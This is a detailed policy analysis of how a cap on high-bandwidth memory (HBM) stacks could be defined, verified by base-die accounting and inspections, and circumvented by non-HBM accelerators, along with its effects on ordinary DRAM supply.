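Since December 2024, a chip that meets any one of the tests has counted as advanced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set the current figures. The agency had meant the December figures to match the old 18 nm standard, but it took them from an industry roadmap that describes a theoretical chip denser than real 18 nm DRAM.

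The correction mattered for CXMT's newest node, G4. A G4 cell covers about 0.0020 µm², and a 16-gigabit die stores 0.24 gigabits per mm². These figures meet both January thresholds but neither of the December ones. The agency doesn't name CXMT, but its definition of advanced DRAM seems to have left out the company's ordinary chips for six weeks. Anyone writing a cap with numerical thresholds like these should first test them on real products.

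The January 2025 rule left the HBM limit at 2. Since then, Washington has mostly changed the rules for the chips that HBM goes into. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers remote access to AI chips and the design and fabrication of advanced chips.

### Testing the definitions on four products

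The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* notes that the stack areas used for the density limit are not public. The areas below are therefore approximate, but most of the results don't depend on the exact values.

| Product | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | HBM in US law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Yes |
| HBM4 | 2,500 | 141 | 18 | Yes |
| DDR5 with stacked dies | 8 | At least 38 | At most 0.2 | No |
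| Wide-interface phone memory | 200 (assumed) | 80 to 120 | 1.7 to 2.5 | Depends on the area |

HBM2E would need a footprint of more than 230 mm², twice its real size, to fall below the threshold. Its bandwidth density is also too high for the exception that allows packaging in China. The older HBM2 delivers about 256 gigabytes a second on 92 mm², or 2.8 gigabytes a second per mm², and could qualify for the exception.

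Server modules with stacked DDR5 dies fall far below a limit of 2. The dies in a stack take turns on the same few data lines, so adding dies raises capacity but not bandwidth. A limit on via equipment, however, would affect these modules.

A cap could later count some phone memory as HBM. Manufacturers plan a type of mobile DRAM with many more data lines than today's LPDDR, mainly to run AI models on phones. If it delivered 200 gigabytes a second, it would count as HBM on an area under 100 mm² and as ordinary memory on anything larger. The agency foresaw that some HBM might go into consumer electronics and covered this in a temporary licence, due to end on 31 December 2026. A permanent cap would need a higher threshold or a separate rule for phones. A threshold of 4 gigabytes a second per mm² would exclude the phone memory and still include HBM2E, though only just.

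The tests for advanced DRAM are much less useful for a cap, because nearly all new memory meets at least one. SK hynix's 1b cells, at about 0.00125 µm², are less than half the cell-area limit, so its ordinary DDR5 counts as advanced just as its HBM does. Only the via count separates the two. HBM4 has more than 20,000 vias per die and HBM2E has several thousand, while a stacked DDR5 die needs hundreds at most. An inspector could count vias before the dies are stacked, when the stack's bandwidth can't yet be measured.

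The density rule has two weak spots. When a stack is inside a package, the calculation uses the area of the package. An HBM2E stack alone in a package 16 mm square would have a density of

460 ÷ 256 = 1.8,

which is below the limit, although the buyer would then have to get the stack out again undamaged. HBM4 would need a package 35 mm square, so the trick becomes less practical with each generation.

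Custom base dies are the other problem. The HBM entry includes stacks joined to a logic chip that acts as a control interface, but excludes packages whose main function is processing. As buyers add their own circuits to the base die in HBM4E, someone will have to decide how much computing a base die can do before the stack counts as a processor. A cap could avoid this question by counting every stack with a base die, whatever the die does.

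### What proposed agreements would do about HBM

An export rule applies only when a stack crosses a border. An international agreement would also have to cover stacks that stay in South Korea or Taiwan, and several proposals would begin inside the factories.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop at any facility whose output inspectors couldn't track. The agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing for replacements and modest growth. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an annex still to be written. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, has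 nearly the same recommendations for a treaty.

Scher and colleagues expect little effect on other products, because today's AI chips can be told apart from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. That is a good argument about finished chips, but inspectors who start with HBM fabrication would work in factories that also make phone memory, and would have to sort wafers there before any chip exists.

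US rules already treat HBM as a sign of an AI chip. Under the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any logic chip made on a 16 nm process or better is a controlled AI chip. A trusted packaging company can rebut this presumption by certifying that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for chip designers that the US government has not approved or authorised.

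Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is technically feasible, partly because only three companies make HBM. Of the eight proposals they compare, six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into chip factories, and the draft by Scher and colleagues isn't one of those three. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas, a global register of the compute supply and a chain of custody for chips. These measures also depend on there being few producers, and would get harder to run if CXMT or another newcomer began making HBM in large volumes.

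### One base die per stack

Every HBM stack has exactly one base die, however many DRAM dies it holds, so counting base dies is a way to check the number of stacks. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it and ask the operator to explain any difference.

Suppose a memory maker declares one million good 12-high stacks, which is about three days of output for the whole industry at the capacity it should reach by the end of 2026. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 88.6% of stacks work, so the company must have started

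1,000,000 ÷ 0.886 ≈ 1,128,000 stacks.

It needed the same number of tested base dies and twelve times as many DRAM dies. Suppose also that the packaging company loses 2% of the stacks when it mounts them beside processors.

| Count | Who has the record | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Good base dies delivered | Foundry or memory maker | 1,128,000 |
| DRAM dies used | Memory maker | 13,536,000 |
| Stacks that pass testing | Memory maker | 1,000,000 |
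| Stacks that fail testing | Memory maker | 128,000 |
| Stacks in working accelerators | Packaging company | 980,000 |
| Stacks lost in packaging | Packaging company | 20,000 |

The base dies should equal the good stacks plus the failed ones, and the good stacks should equal those in working accelerators plus those lost in packaging. Real factories also keep stock, so an inspector would compare a whole period:

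opening stock + received = shipped + scrapped + closing stock.

Counting DRAM dies alone would be much less precise. At 300 working dies per wafer, the company used about 45,000 DRAM wafers. If it claimed only 297 per wafer, nobody outside the factory could disprove the figure, and it would have 135,000 unreported dies. Those would make 11,300 stacks, of which about 10,000 would work, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

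The hidden stacks would still need 11,300 base dies. At about 440 dies per wafer, that is 26 wafers, or roughly one of the 25-wafer boxes that factories use to move wafers. To cheat on both the stack count and the base die count, the company would have to hide those wafers too, and they would show up in the records of whoever made them.

SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so two companies in two countries hold separate records of each delivery. Samsung and Micron make their own base dies, so an inspector could only compare records from different parts of the same company and would also have to count wafers on the base-die line.

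### Where a shortfall could hide

The table works only if someone counts the failed stacks. If inspectors estimate them from a declared yield instead, a small error goes a long way. A company whose bonds succeed 99% of the time could claim 98.8%. The expected share of good stacks would drop to

0.988^12 ≈ 86.5%,

and the 1,128,000 base dies would account for only about 976,000 good stacks. The other 24,000 could leave the factory without appearing in any record, and no outsider could tell 98.8% from 99%.

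Yields also change quickly, as Samsung's reportedly did with HBM4. If a company with an 80% yield were still declaring 70%, it would report only 875,000 of every million good stacks it made.

The remedy is to require the company to keep its failed stacks. Scher and colleagues would treat broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and would ban the resale of salvaged parts without permission. Under the same rule for stacks, the company would have to show inspectors 128,000 failed stacks on demand or explain where they were. Inspectors could then check the total without knowing the yield.

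They would, however, need to know that the failures were real. Suppose 10,000 of the 128,000 stacks in the scrap store work perfectly and are waiting for a buyer. An inspector who picks 60 at random and retests them would miss all the good ones with a probability of only

(118,000 ÷ 128,000)^60 ≈ 0.8%.

If only 1% of the scrap were good, testing 300 stacks would find at least one good one 95% of the time, so inspectors would not need to test many. Testers sometimes reject good stacks by mistake, so a few passes on retesting would be normal. A stack that failed at full speed might also run well enough at a lower speed for a buyer who can't get HBM any other way. Destroying the scrap soon after the inspection would keep both kinds of stack from being used.

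At ten million stacks a month, a 1% discrepancy across the industry over a year would be 1.2 million stacks, enough for 150,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. US law sets a 1% threshold for a much smaller flow. Under the exception for packaging in China, some exporters must compare the number of HBM units sent to the packaging site with the number that come back inside finished chips. If the difference exceeds 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments to the parties involved until it has an explanation, and must report to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 60 days if it finds none. The agency expected about ten such reports a year. The same procedure would suit a cap on stacks, but the tolerance would have to be far tighter.

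### Records and inspections

A regulator would need matching records from four kinds of company:

- From whoever makes the base dies: wafers started, dies that passed testing, and deliveries to each customer.
- From the memory maker: wafers processed for vias, stacks started on the bonders, and test results for each stack.
- From the packaging company: stacks received, mounted, returned and scrapped.
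- From the accelerator designer: chips sold, with the number and type of stacks in each.

Inspectors would find it hard to trace the source of a mismatch from totals alone. A serial number stored in each stack's base die would help by letting them follow a single stack from the memory factory to an accelerator. Scher and colleagues already want serial numbers, where available, in their register of AI chips, which governments would have to update at least every 90 days.

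Inspectors would then visit at short notice to count stock, read serial numbers and retest scrap. They couldn't rely on watching the gates, because the stacks are so small and light. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. An HBM4 stack weighs around a quarter of a gram, so ten thousand of them would weigh about 2.5 kilograms and fit in a briefcase.

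Nuclear safeguards are a closer model. Scher and colleagues quote the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying it runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals on equipment and materials. Cameras and seals would suit the scrap store and the room where finished stacks wait for shipment. A memory factory moves far more items than a nuclear plant, but each stack is a separate, numbered object, while nuclear inspectors often have to measure powders and liquids.

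The best place to apply the cap is the memory maker's final test, where finished stacks can be counted unambiguously. For now, packaging would be a good place for a second count because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading AI chips. But the SPHBM4 standard lets stacks sit on cheaper substrates, so more companies may soon be able to mount them, and each would be another site to inspect.

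### Stacks, gigabytes or bandwidth

Under a limit of one million stacks, the total amount of memory would still depend on how tall the stacks were. With 24-gigabit dies, a million stacks hold 36 million gigabytes if each is 12 dies high and 48 million if each is 16 high. Manufacturers under the cap would build taller stacks, as far as yields and the height limit allowed.

A cap measured in gigabytes would remove that incentive but encourage makers to raise the speed of each gigabyte instead, as they did with HBM4. A cap on total bandwidth would limit speed but let makers add capacity freely, which also helps AI chips by making room for larger models and longer texts.

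Counting base dies works as a check under all three. The regulator would count stacks, then multiply by the rated capacity or bandwidth of each type. The cap could also limit both total capacity and total bandwidth, and a manufacturer would have to stop when it reached either limit. That would be harder to negotiate but would leave less room to redesign stacks around the cap.

### The trade-secret problem

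A full count of base dies and good stacks would reveal a manufacturer's yield. In the example, anyone who saw the first three lines of the ledger could work out that 88.6% of stacks succeed. A customer such as Nvidia could use the yield to negotiate prices, because a rise from 60% to 80% cuts the cost per good stack by a quarter if each attempt costs the same. A rival would learn how far behind it was.

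Inspectors could keep the figures confidential and publish only whether the totals matched. Software could also compare encrypted records from the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging company, and report only a mismatch. Either method would protect the totals, but the people retesting scrap would still see how stacks fail, which is probably more useful to a competitor than the yield.

The nationality of the inspectors would matter as well. The United States and China would lead the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but most of the factories to inspect are in South Korea. The South Korean government would have good reason to refuse Chinese or American inspectors at SK hynix and Samsung. For sensitive data centres, the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. The same concession in a memory factory would weaken the count, because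 someone has to inspect the scrap store in person. Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that tracking is feasible is purely technical, so it doesn't settle whether South Korea would admit the inspectors.

All sides might accept a neutral body with staff from countries that make no memory. It would still need people who understand HBM testing, most of whom have worked for the three companies.

### Supercomputers, routers and permitted chips

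Some HBM goes into machines that the cap is not meant to limit. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, built for scientific simulation, has about 159,000 processors with four HBM2 stacks each. Some chips for large internet routers use HBM to hold data packets while the network is busy. The Next Platform thinks China almost certainly intended to use HBM in the supercomputers it planned for 2025 and 2026.

According to the same article, the US export control benefits buyers elsewhere, because stacks that China can't buy become available to Nvidia, AMD and others. A worldwide cap would not free up stacks in this way. Laboratories and router makers would compete with AI companies for a fixed number of stacks, and would often be outbid.

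A reserve for these users would take little of the industry's output. At ten million stacks a month, Fugaku's 636,000 stacks are about two days of production, so 1% of a year's production would supply nearly two such machines. Router chips are easy to exempt by type, since they are poorly suited to training AI models. Supercomputers are harder to exempt, because many of the newest ones use the same accelerators as AI data centres. An exemption for science would then depend on how people used the machine after delivery, which a count at the memory factory can't show.

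US law does not apply its HBM controls to stacks inside a permitted chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing case by case whether Chinese buyers could have AI chips below a certain processing power and with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of total memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. An H200 has six HBM3E stacks, so a licence for 100,000 of them would allow 600,000 stacks into China, although the same buyer could expect a refusal if it asked for the stacks alone. The bandwidth limit does restrict the memory in each chip. Only two HBM4 stacks, at 2,500 gigabytes a second each, would fit under it.

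That approach makes sense for an export control meant to stop China from building its own accelerators with imported memory. Under a cap on world output, exempting the stacks in permitted chips would create a large loophole. Every manufacturer would have a reason to describe its stacks as bound for permitted chips, and the regulator would have to track each stack to its final package to know whether it counted. Someone could also buy cheap permitted chips and remove the memory, if the stacks survived removal.

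It would be simpler to count every stack at the memory maker's final test and decide afterwards who gets them. Governments could then reserve shares of a single total for science, networks and approved AI chips. A mistake about a chip's purpose would give stacks to the wrong buyer but would not increase the total.

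## Would AI chips move to other memory?

A cap on HBM stacks would slow AI only to the extent that AI computing depends on HBM. Some chips for running AI models already use other memory. The cap's effect depends on how well those chips perform and how much speed their buyers would give up once they couldn't get more HBM.

### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

According to Patel and colleagues, most text generation runs short of memory bandwidth long before it runs short of arithmetic, because the chip has to read weights and the KV cache again for every token. For one user on one chip, and ignoring the cache, the limit is

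tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of the model's many blocks, so they read only a fraction of their weights for each token. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026) reports a comparison of two open models that Intel presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The trillion-weight Kimi K2 needs about seven times as much memory to hold its weights as Llama 2 70B, but reads about a quarter as many bytes per token. If Llama 2's 70 billion weights take two bytes each, that model holds 140 gigabytes and reads them all for every token. Kimi K2 would then hold about 1,000 gigabytes and read about 35.

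A Rubin chip with eight HBM4 stacks at 2.5 terabytes a second can read 20 terabytes a second. Intel's D-270, which uses the same type of memory as a phone, manages 1.5. For a model that reads 35 gigabytes per token, the limits are:

- Rubin: 20,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 570 tokens a second.
- D-270: 1,500 ÷ 35 ≈ 43 tokens a second.

Neither chip could hold the whole model. Holding it would take four Rubins or three of the largest D-270s. The chips could read their parts of the model in parallel, which would be faster if the links between them could keep up.

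The D-270 uses about 0.2% of its peak arithmetic capacity in this example. Each weight needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes 70 billion operations. At 43 tokens a second, the chip does 3 trillion operations a second, out of a peak of 1.3 quadrillion.

Speculative decoding uses some of the idle capacity. The system guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Intel reported that mixture-of-experts models accepted 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass with this technique, which would raise the D-270 to about 125 to 210 tokens a second. An HBM chip can use the same technique, so the gap would remain.

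### Accelerators without HBM in late 2026

The table applies the same calculation to one HBM chip and four products without conventional HBM. The speeds are upper limits for one user on one card.

| Product | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens per second at 35 GB each | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 20 | 570 | In production |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 46 to 51 | On sale |
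| Intel D-270 | LPDDR5X | Up to 480 | 1.5 | 43 | Full launch due in 2027 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 | 7.4 | 210 | Selected customers evaluating it |
| Qualcomm AI250 | DRAM stacked on processors | 768 | 133 ("effective") | 3,800 | Due in mid-2027 |

Intel's D-270 has 1,280 data lines to its memory, according to Killian's *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives the bandwidth. TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026) reports that customers were to get samples in the second half of 2026. Intel's own card will have 160 gigabytes of memory, and other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480.

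The AI200 is the strongest of the designs with ordinary memory. Qualcomm's *AI200* product page gives a bandwidth of 414 terabytes a second for a rack of 56 cards, or 7.4 per card. Phone memory can supply roughly that much. A card with 768 gigabytes needs 384 dies of 2 gigabytes. Each die has 16 data lines and, at the speed of Intel's memory, delivers about 19 gigabytes a second, so together they deliver 7.3 terabytes a second. Qualcomm must therefore be reading every die at once over some 6,000 data lines, probably from several processors on each card. In November 2026 Qualcomm opened the AI200 to selected customers for evaluation through the cloud company Cirrascale. Qualcomm lists bandwidth and capacity for the card but no token speeds.

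In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's input before it starts to answer. Prefill processes many tokens for each read of the weights, so arithmetic limits it more than memory bandwidth does (Lockwood, *Rubin CPX*). Nvidia had dropped the chip from its roadmap by its March 2026 conference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) suggests that Nvidia had shifted its attention to Groq 3, a processor based on technology it licensed from the startup Groq. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, reports that CPX may return with the Feynman generation in 2028.

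Groq 3 keeps the weights in SRAM, fast memory built into the processor. Its published speed is the most impressive of any chip without HBM. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that a Groq 3 system generated 3,400 tokens a second in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, using the open model Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context. The nearest alternative was a quarter as fast. NVIDIA also said then that the system was in full production.

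The drawback is that each Groq 3 chip has only 512 megabytes of SRAM, so a rack of 256 chips has 131 gigabytes, less than half of what one Rubin chip carries. Kimi K2's weights alone would fill nearly eight racks. Nvidia therefore sells Groq 3 as an addition to Rubin systems, which process the context and share the work on every layer of the model. Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon similarly uses its own Trainium chips for prefill and hardware from Cerebras, which also relies on SRAM, to generate the answer. Rubin and Trainium both use HBM, so both systems would still need some.

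### Training and inference

Training a model on existing text resembles prefill, because the chip processes long passages at once and uses each weight for many tokens. The D-270 could process about 430 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once (1.3 quadrillion ÷ 70 billion ÷ 43). A training batch easily supplies that many tokens at once, unlike text generation for a few users. In that respect, slower memory hurts training less than it hurts text generation.

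The chips without HBM are also poorly suited to other demands of training. Thousands of accelerators have to exchange results constantly, and they must also store the intermediate values used to correct the weights. Intel and Qualcomm connect their cards through PCIe, the standard server slot. The version Intel uses carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, a small fraction of the card's memory bandwidth. Both companies sell these products for inference. Patel and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, every leading accelerator used for training or inference had HBM.

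However, much of what developers call training is now inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and the developer adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. Patel and colleagues describe it as a huge part of reinforcement learning, which they consider the main driver of AI progress. Nobody is waiting for an individual answer, so a developer short of HBM could generate attempts on LPDDR cards and save its HBM chips for updating the weights. The training run would take longer if each attempt took hours. Still, under an HBM cap meant to slow frontier development, developers could move this work to other memory more easily than the rest.

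### The argument over slower chips

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Dylan Patel gave his bandwidth figures, asked him in March 2026 whether future accelerators could use commodity DRAM to get more bits from each wafer. Dwarkesh argued that if AI agents spend hours working on their own, they don't need to answer quickly, so a company could offer a slow version of its model on cheaper memory.

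Dylan Patel answered that nobody wants to use a slow model. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at about half the speed on the HBM chips it already has, and said this lack of demand is why it doesn't. A task that now takes hours would take a day, and the most valuable work is usually urgent.

Besides objecting to the arithmetic capacity that DDR would waste, he said that bandwidth per wafer matters much more than bits per wafer.

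The table uses approximate numbers to test his claim about wafers. It assumes that LPDDR5X stores as many bits per wafer as DDR5, and that GDDR7 takes 1.7 times the wafer area, as TrendForce estimated. It ignores most manufacturing losses.

| Memory | Gigabytes per wafer | Bandwidth per unit | Bandwidth per wafer (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 3,500 | 8 GB/s per 2 GB die | 14 |
| LPDDR5X | 3,500 | 19 GB/s per 2 GB die | 34 |
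| GDDR7 | 2,100 | 112 GB/s per 2 GB die | 115 |
| HBM4, 12-high | 1,200 | 2,500 GB/s per 36 GB stack | 83 |

Dylan Patel is clearly right about DDR5, which gives a sixth of HBM4's bandwidth per wafer. LPDDR5X gives about 40%. GDDR7 gives more than a 12-high HBM4 stack, so bandwidth per wafer can't be why AI companies don't use it. The better explanation, which Patel also mentions, is the limited room for memory connections along the processor's edge. The RTX Pro 6000 has a very large chip but gets at most 1.8 terabytes a second from GDDR7, so matching the memory bandwidth of one Rubin would take eleven of them.

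Designers can get around the edge limit to some extent. Cutting a die of 26 by 33 millimetres into four equal pieces doubles the total edge, from 118 to 236 millimetres. Designers can also match a slower memory with a smaller processor. Intel's chip does about 870 operations for every byte it can read. Lockwood's figures imply that Rubin's peak is about 25 quadrillion operations a second at 4-bit precision, or 1,250 per byte. Halving the precision usually doubles the speed, so Rubin would do about 600 per byte at Intel's 8 bits. The two chips' ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth are therefore closer than Dylan Patel's remark about wasted arithmetic suggests. However, a model has to be spread over more chips if they are small, and exchanging data between them takes more time and power.

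### What changes when HBM is legally scarce

Dylan Patel was describing a market in which companies can get more HBM by outbidding others. Under a cap, the highest bidders would still get fast chips, but everyone else would have to choose between slow tokens and none. This weakens the claim that nobody wants a slow model, though it doesn't refute his point about urgent work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold half-price batch processing to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours, so some demand for slower service existed even without a cap.

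The quickest adjustment would not require any new chips. Operators could run their HBM accelerators in the slow mode that Dylan Patel described. Suppose a model reads 35 gigabytes of weights per step and each user's cache adds 2 gigabytes. A chip serving eight users reads

35 + (8 × 2) = 51 gigabytes per step.

At half the speed it has time to read 102 gigabytes, enough for 33 users. Each gets half as many tokens, so total output roughly doubles. In this example, Dylan Patel's factor of four or five is possible only if the fast service handles two or three users at a time. Larger groups of users also read more of a mixture-of-experts model's weights, which reduces the gain.

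Even a doubling would greatly weaken a moderate cap. If a cap removed a quarter of the HBM that companies wanted, they could restore total token output by running a third of the remaining chips at half speed. If the gain were 4.5 times, they would need to slow only a tenth of them.

Developers would also use memory more sparingly. Patel and colleagues observe that models grow to fill whatever HBM is available, and that engineers stop using techniques such as storing weights at lower precision as soon as a new chip gives them more memory. Under a cap, developers would return to those techniques. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would halve the weight data read per token, with some loss of quality.

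Chips with commodity memory would take longer to arrive, since Intel's and Qualcomm's are only now reaching customers. In the long run, though, the cap would help supply them. If it moved 100,000 wafers a month from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, and AI companies bought all of that DRAM as LPDDR5X, they would recover about 40% of the lost bandwidth, so a 25% cut in HBM would become a 15% cut in the memory bandwidth of new AI chips. Foundries could make some of the processors with capacity that Rubin chips would otherwise have used.

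### Stacked memory that a narrow rule might miss

Qualcomm's AI250, due in mid-2027, shows how quickly a definition of HBM could go out of date. It uses a technology Qualcomm calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which puts the processor directly under the DRAM instead of beside it, so data travels only up and down. According to Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026), the design needs no silicon interposer and can use standard packaging.

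HBC does not replace the main accelerator. Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) explains that the layer under the memory handles the operations that need the most data and sends on only the results. Qualcomm's *AI250* page lists 133 terabytes a second of "effective" bandwidth per card, meaning the rate at which the processor can read from the memory above it. This isn't directly comparable with HBM4's 2.5 terabytes a second per stack, which is the rate for data leaving the stack.

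Outsiders are less sure how much of HBC is new. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) says it is "not really new tech or much tech at all". Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap at Investor Day 2026* (2026) describes it as stacked LPDDR and says Qualcomm's revenue target depends on manufacturing it at extreme scale. The same report forecasts that Qualcomm will sell versions in China designed to stay under US limits.

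Whether a cap would cover HBC depends on the cap's wording. A card using HBC would need more than 66,000 mm² of memory, an area larger than a sheet of A4 paper, to fall below the US density threshold of 2 gigabytes a second per mm². But that assumes regulators count bandwidth that never leaves the package. A maker could also argue that HBC falls under the US exclusion for packages that mainly do processing, unless the cap counted every stack with a base die.

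A quota on TSV wafers could also miss some of these designs. If a manufacturer bonds a single layer of DRAM face down onto a processor, power and signals can enter through vias in the processor, and the DRAM may need none. The foundry would then make the vias, and the memory factory would ship wafers that look ordinary. With two or more layers of DRAM, at least some of the memory dies would need vias.

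Stacked flash is further off. SanDisk and SK hynix agreed in 2025 to work on a specification for high-bandwidth flash, which joins flash dies in a stack much as HBM joins DRAM dies. Flash is dense and keeps its data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. It would suit a model's weights, which stay the same until the operator loads a new version, but the KV cache changes with every token and would have to remain in DRAM. The US definition applies to DRAM, so it probably would not cover flash. A quota on DRAM lines would not cover flash either, because flash is made in different factories.

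### HBM already installed

A cap on new stacks would leave the many existing ones in use. Dylan Patel estimates that the data centre capacity added in the United States in 2026 is about 20 gigawatts. If each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is enough for ten million accelerators. With eight stacks each, they would hold 80 million stacks, about eight months of world output at the rate expected by the end of 2026. This figure is rough, because some of the capacity serves other purposes and older chips have fewer stacks.

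If HBM output has grown by 50% a year, the total number of stacks ever made is about three times the latest year's output. Without a cap, the next year's output would add 50% to that total. If output were capped at three quarters of the latest year's level, it would add only 25%, and the total would still double in four years. The cap would therefore slow the growth of AI computing well before stopping it.

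Old chips also hold their value when new ones are scarce. Dylan Patel calculates that running an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and he has seen AI companies sign new two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. He thinks an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago, because better models get more valuable work out of the same hardware. Under a cap, owners would have even more reason to keep old accelerators running.

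Patel and colleagues cite data from large cloud companies showing that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures, so part of each year's quota would go to replacing failed memory. Stacks can also be reused in another chip. The same article describes a network of companies through which HBM reached China inside other packages, for buyers there to desolder and reuse. A cap would make that trade more profitable everywhere, and a register of new stacks would have to keep tracking them after their first accelerator was scrapped.

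### How broad the rule would have to be

Regulators could try to close the gaps by lowering the bandwidth-density threshold. A GDDR7 die delivers about 112 gigabytes a second from roughly 65 mm², or 1.7 GB/s per mm². A threshold low enough to cover GDDR7 would also cover the gaming cards that use it, and probably the wide-interface memory planned for phones. LPDDR5X is at about 0.5, so a threshold low enough to cover the AI200 would also cover nearly every new phone.

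They could instead limit an accelerator's total memory bandwidth, as the United States does for some exports to China. The US limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second would narrowly rule out the AI200, but four D-270s could still do much of the same work. Lowering the limit to 1,500 would restrict the D-270 along with Nvidia's fastest graphics cards.

The remaining option is to check who buys ordinary memory and why. One rack of AI200 cards holds 43 terabytes of LPDDR5X, about as much as 3,600 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. Memory makers would have to report which customers were building AI systems, and inspectors would have to track dies that look the same whether they end up in a phone or a rack.

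Exempting commodity memory from the rule might not protect the people who buy it. LPDDR5X needs about two and a half times as many wafers as HBM4 for the same bandwidth. If AI companies used LPDDR5X to replace more than 40% of the bandwidth they lost, they would use more wafers than the cap had freed, leaving less DRAM for phones and PCs than before.

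## How would each cap change the supply of ordinary memory?

An HBM cap would increase the supply of ordinary memory, because manufacturers could use the freed wafers to make DDR5 and LPDDR. A general EUV cap would reduce it, mostly by slowing growth after about 2028. Until then, a shortage of clean rooms (the dust-free halls that hold the machines) limits memory makers more than a shortage of scanners does.

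### What an HBM cap would give back

If every HBM wafer became a commodity wafer, the output of ordinary memory would grow by

HBM's share of DRAM wafers ÷ commodity DRAM's share.

TrendForce's estimates for the three big makers give these gains:

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | Commodity share | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 82% | 22% |
| 2026 | 22% | 78% | 28% |
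| 2027 | 30% | 70% | 43% |

In 2026, the industry would lose the 9% of its bits that are HBM and gain ordinary memory equal to about 26% of its original bits, because a gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

These figures assume that a freed wafer holds as many bits as the average commodity wafer. It would probably hold somewhat more, since HBM lines run newer nodes than the lines that still make DDR4. But 22% is HBM's share at the end of 2026, and using the average for the year, which was nearer 20%, would lower the gain to 25%.

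A cap would probably not ban HBM altogether. If it cut HBM wafers by a quarter, from 400,000 a month to 300,000, ordinary output would rise by 7%. If it held HBM at 22% of wafers through 2027 instead of letting it reach 30%, there would be

78 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.11

times as much ordinary memory at the end of 2027 as without a cap. In that case buyers would see little change from today, but they would avoid the next round of crowding out.

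### How quickly the lines could switch

Manufacturers wouldn't have to design new dies for standard products. They already make commodity DRAM on the nodes they use for HBM, so they would mainly need to load different masks. Moving to a newer node at the same time would take much longer, because they would have to change machines and chemicals.

Manufacturers can't turn a half-finished HBM wafer into DDR5, though. If a wafer takes about three months to make and the cap came without notice, the first three months of output would be HBM that the manufacturer couldn't sell. The first year's gain in ordinary memory supply would fall from 28% to 21%. Three months' warning would avoid most of this loss.

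The freed wafers would also put pressure on packaging and testing. An HBM4 wafer has about 440 dies, while a DDR5 wafer has about 1,750 smaller ones. Every 100,000 wafers a month switched from HBM4 to DDR5 would send 175 million dies a month to the plants that package ordinary memory. Some buyers would be slow to use them. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes that carmakers need a long time to approve new parts.

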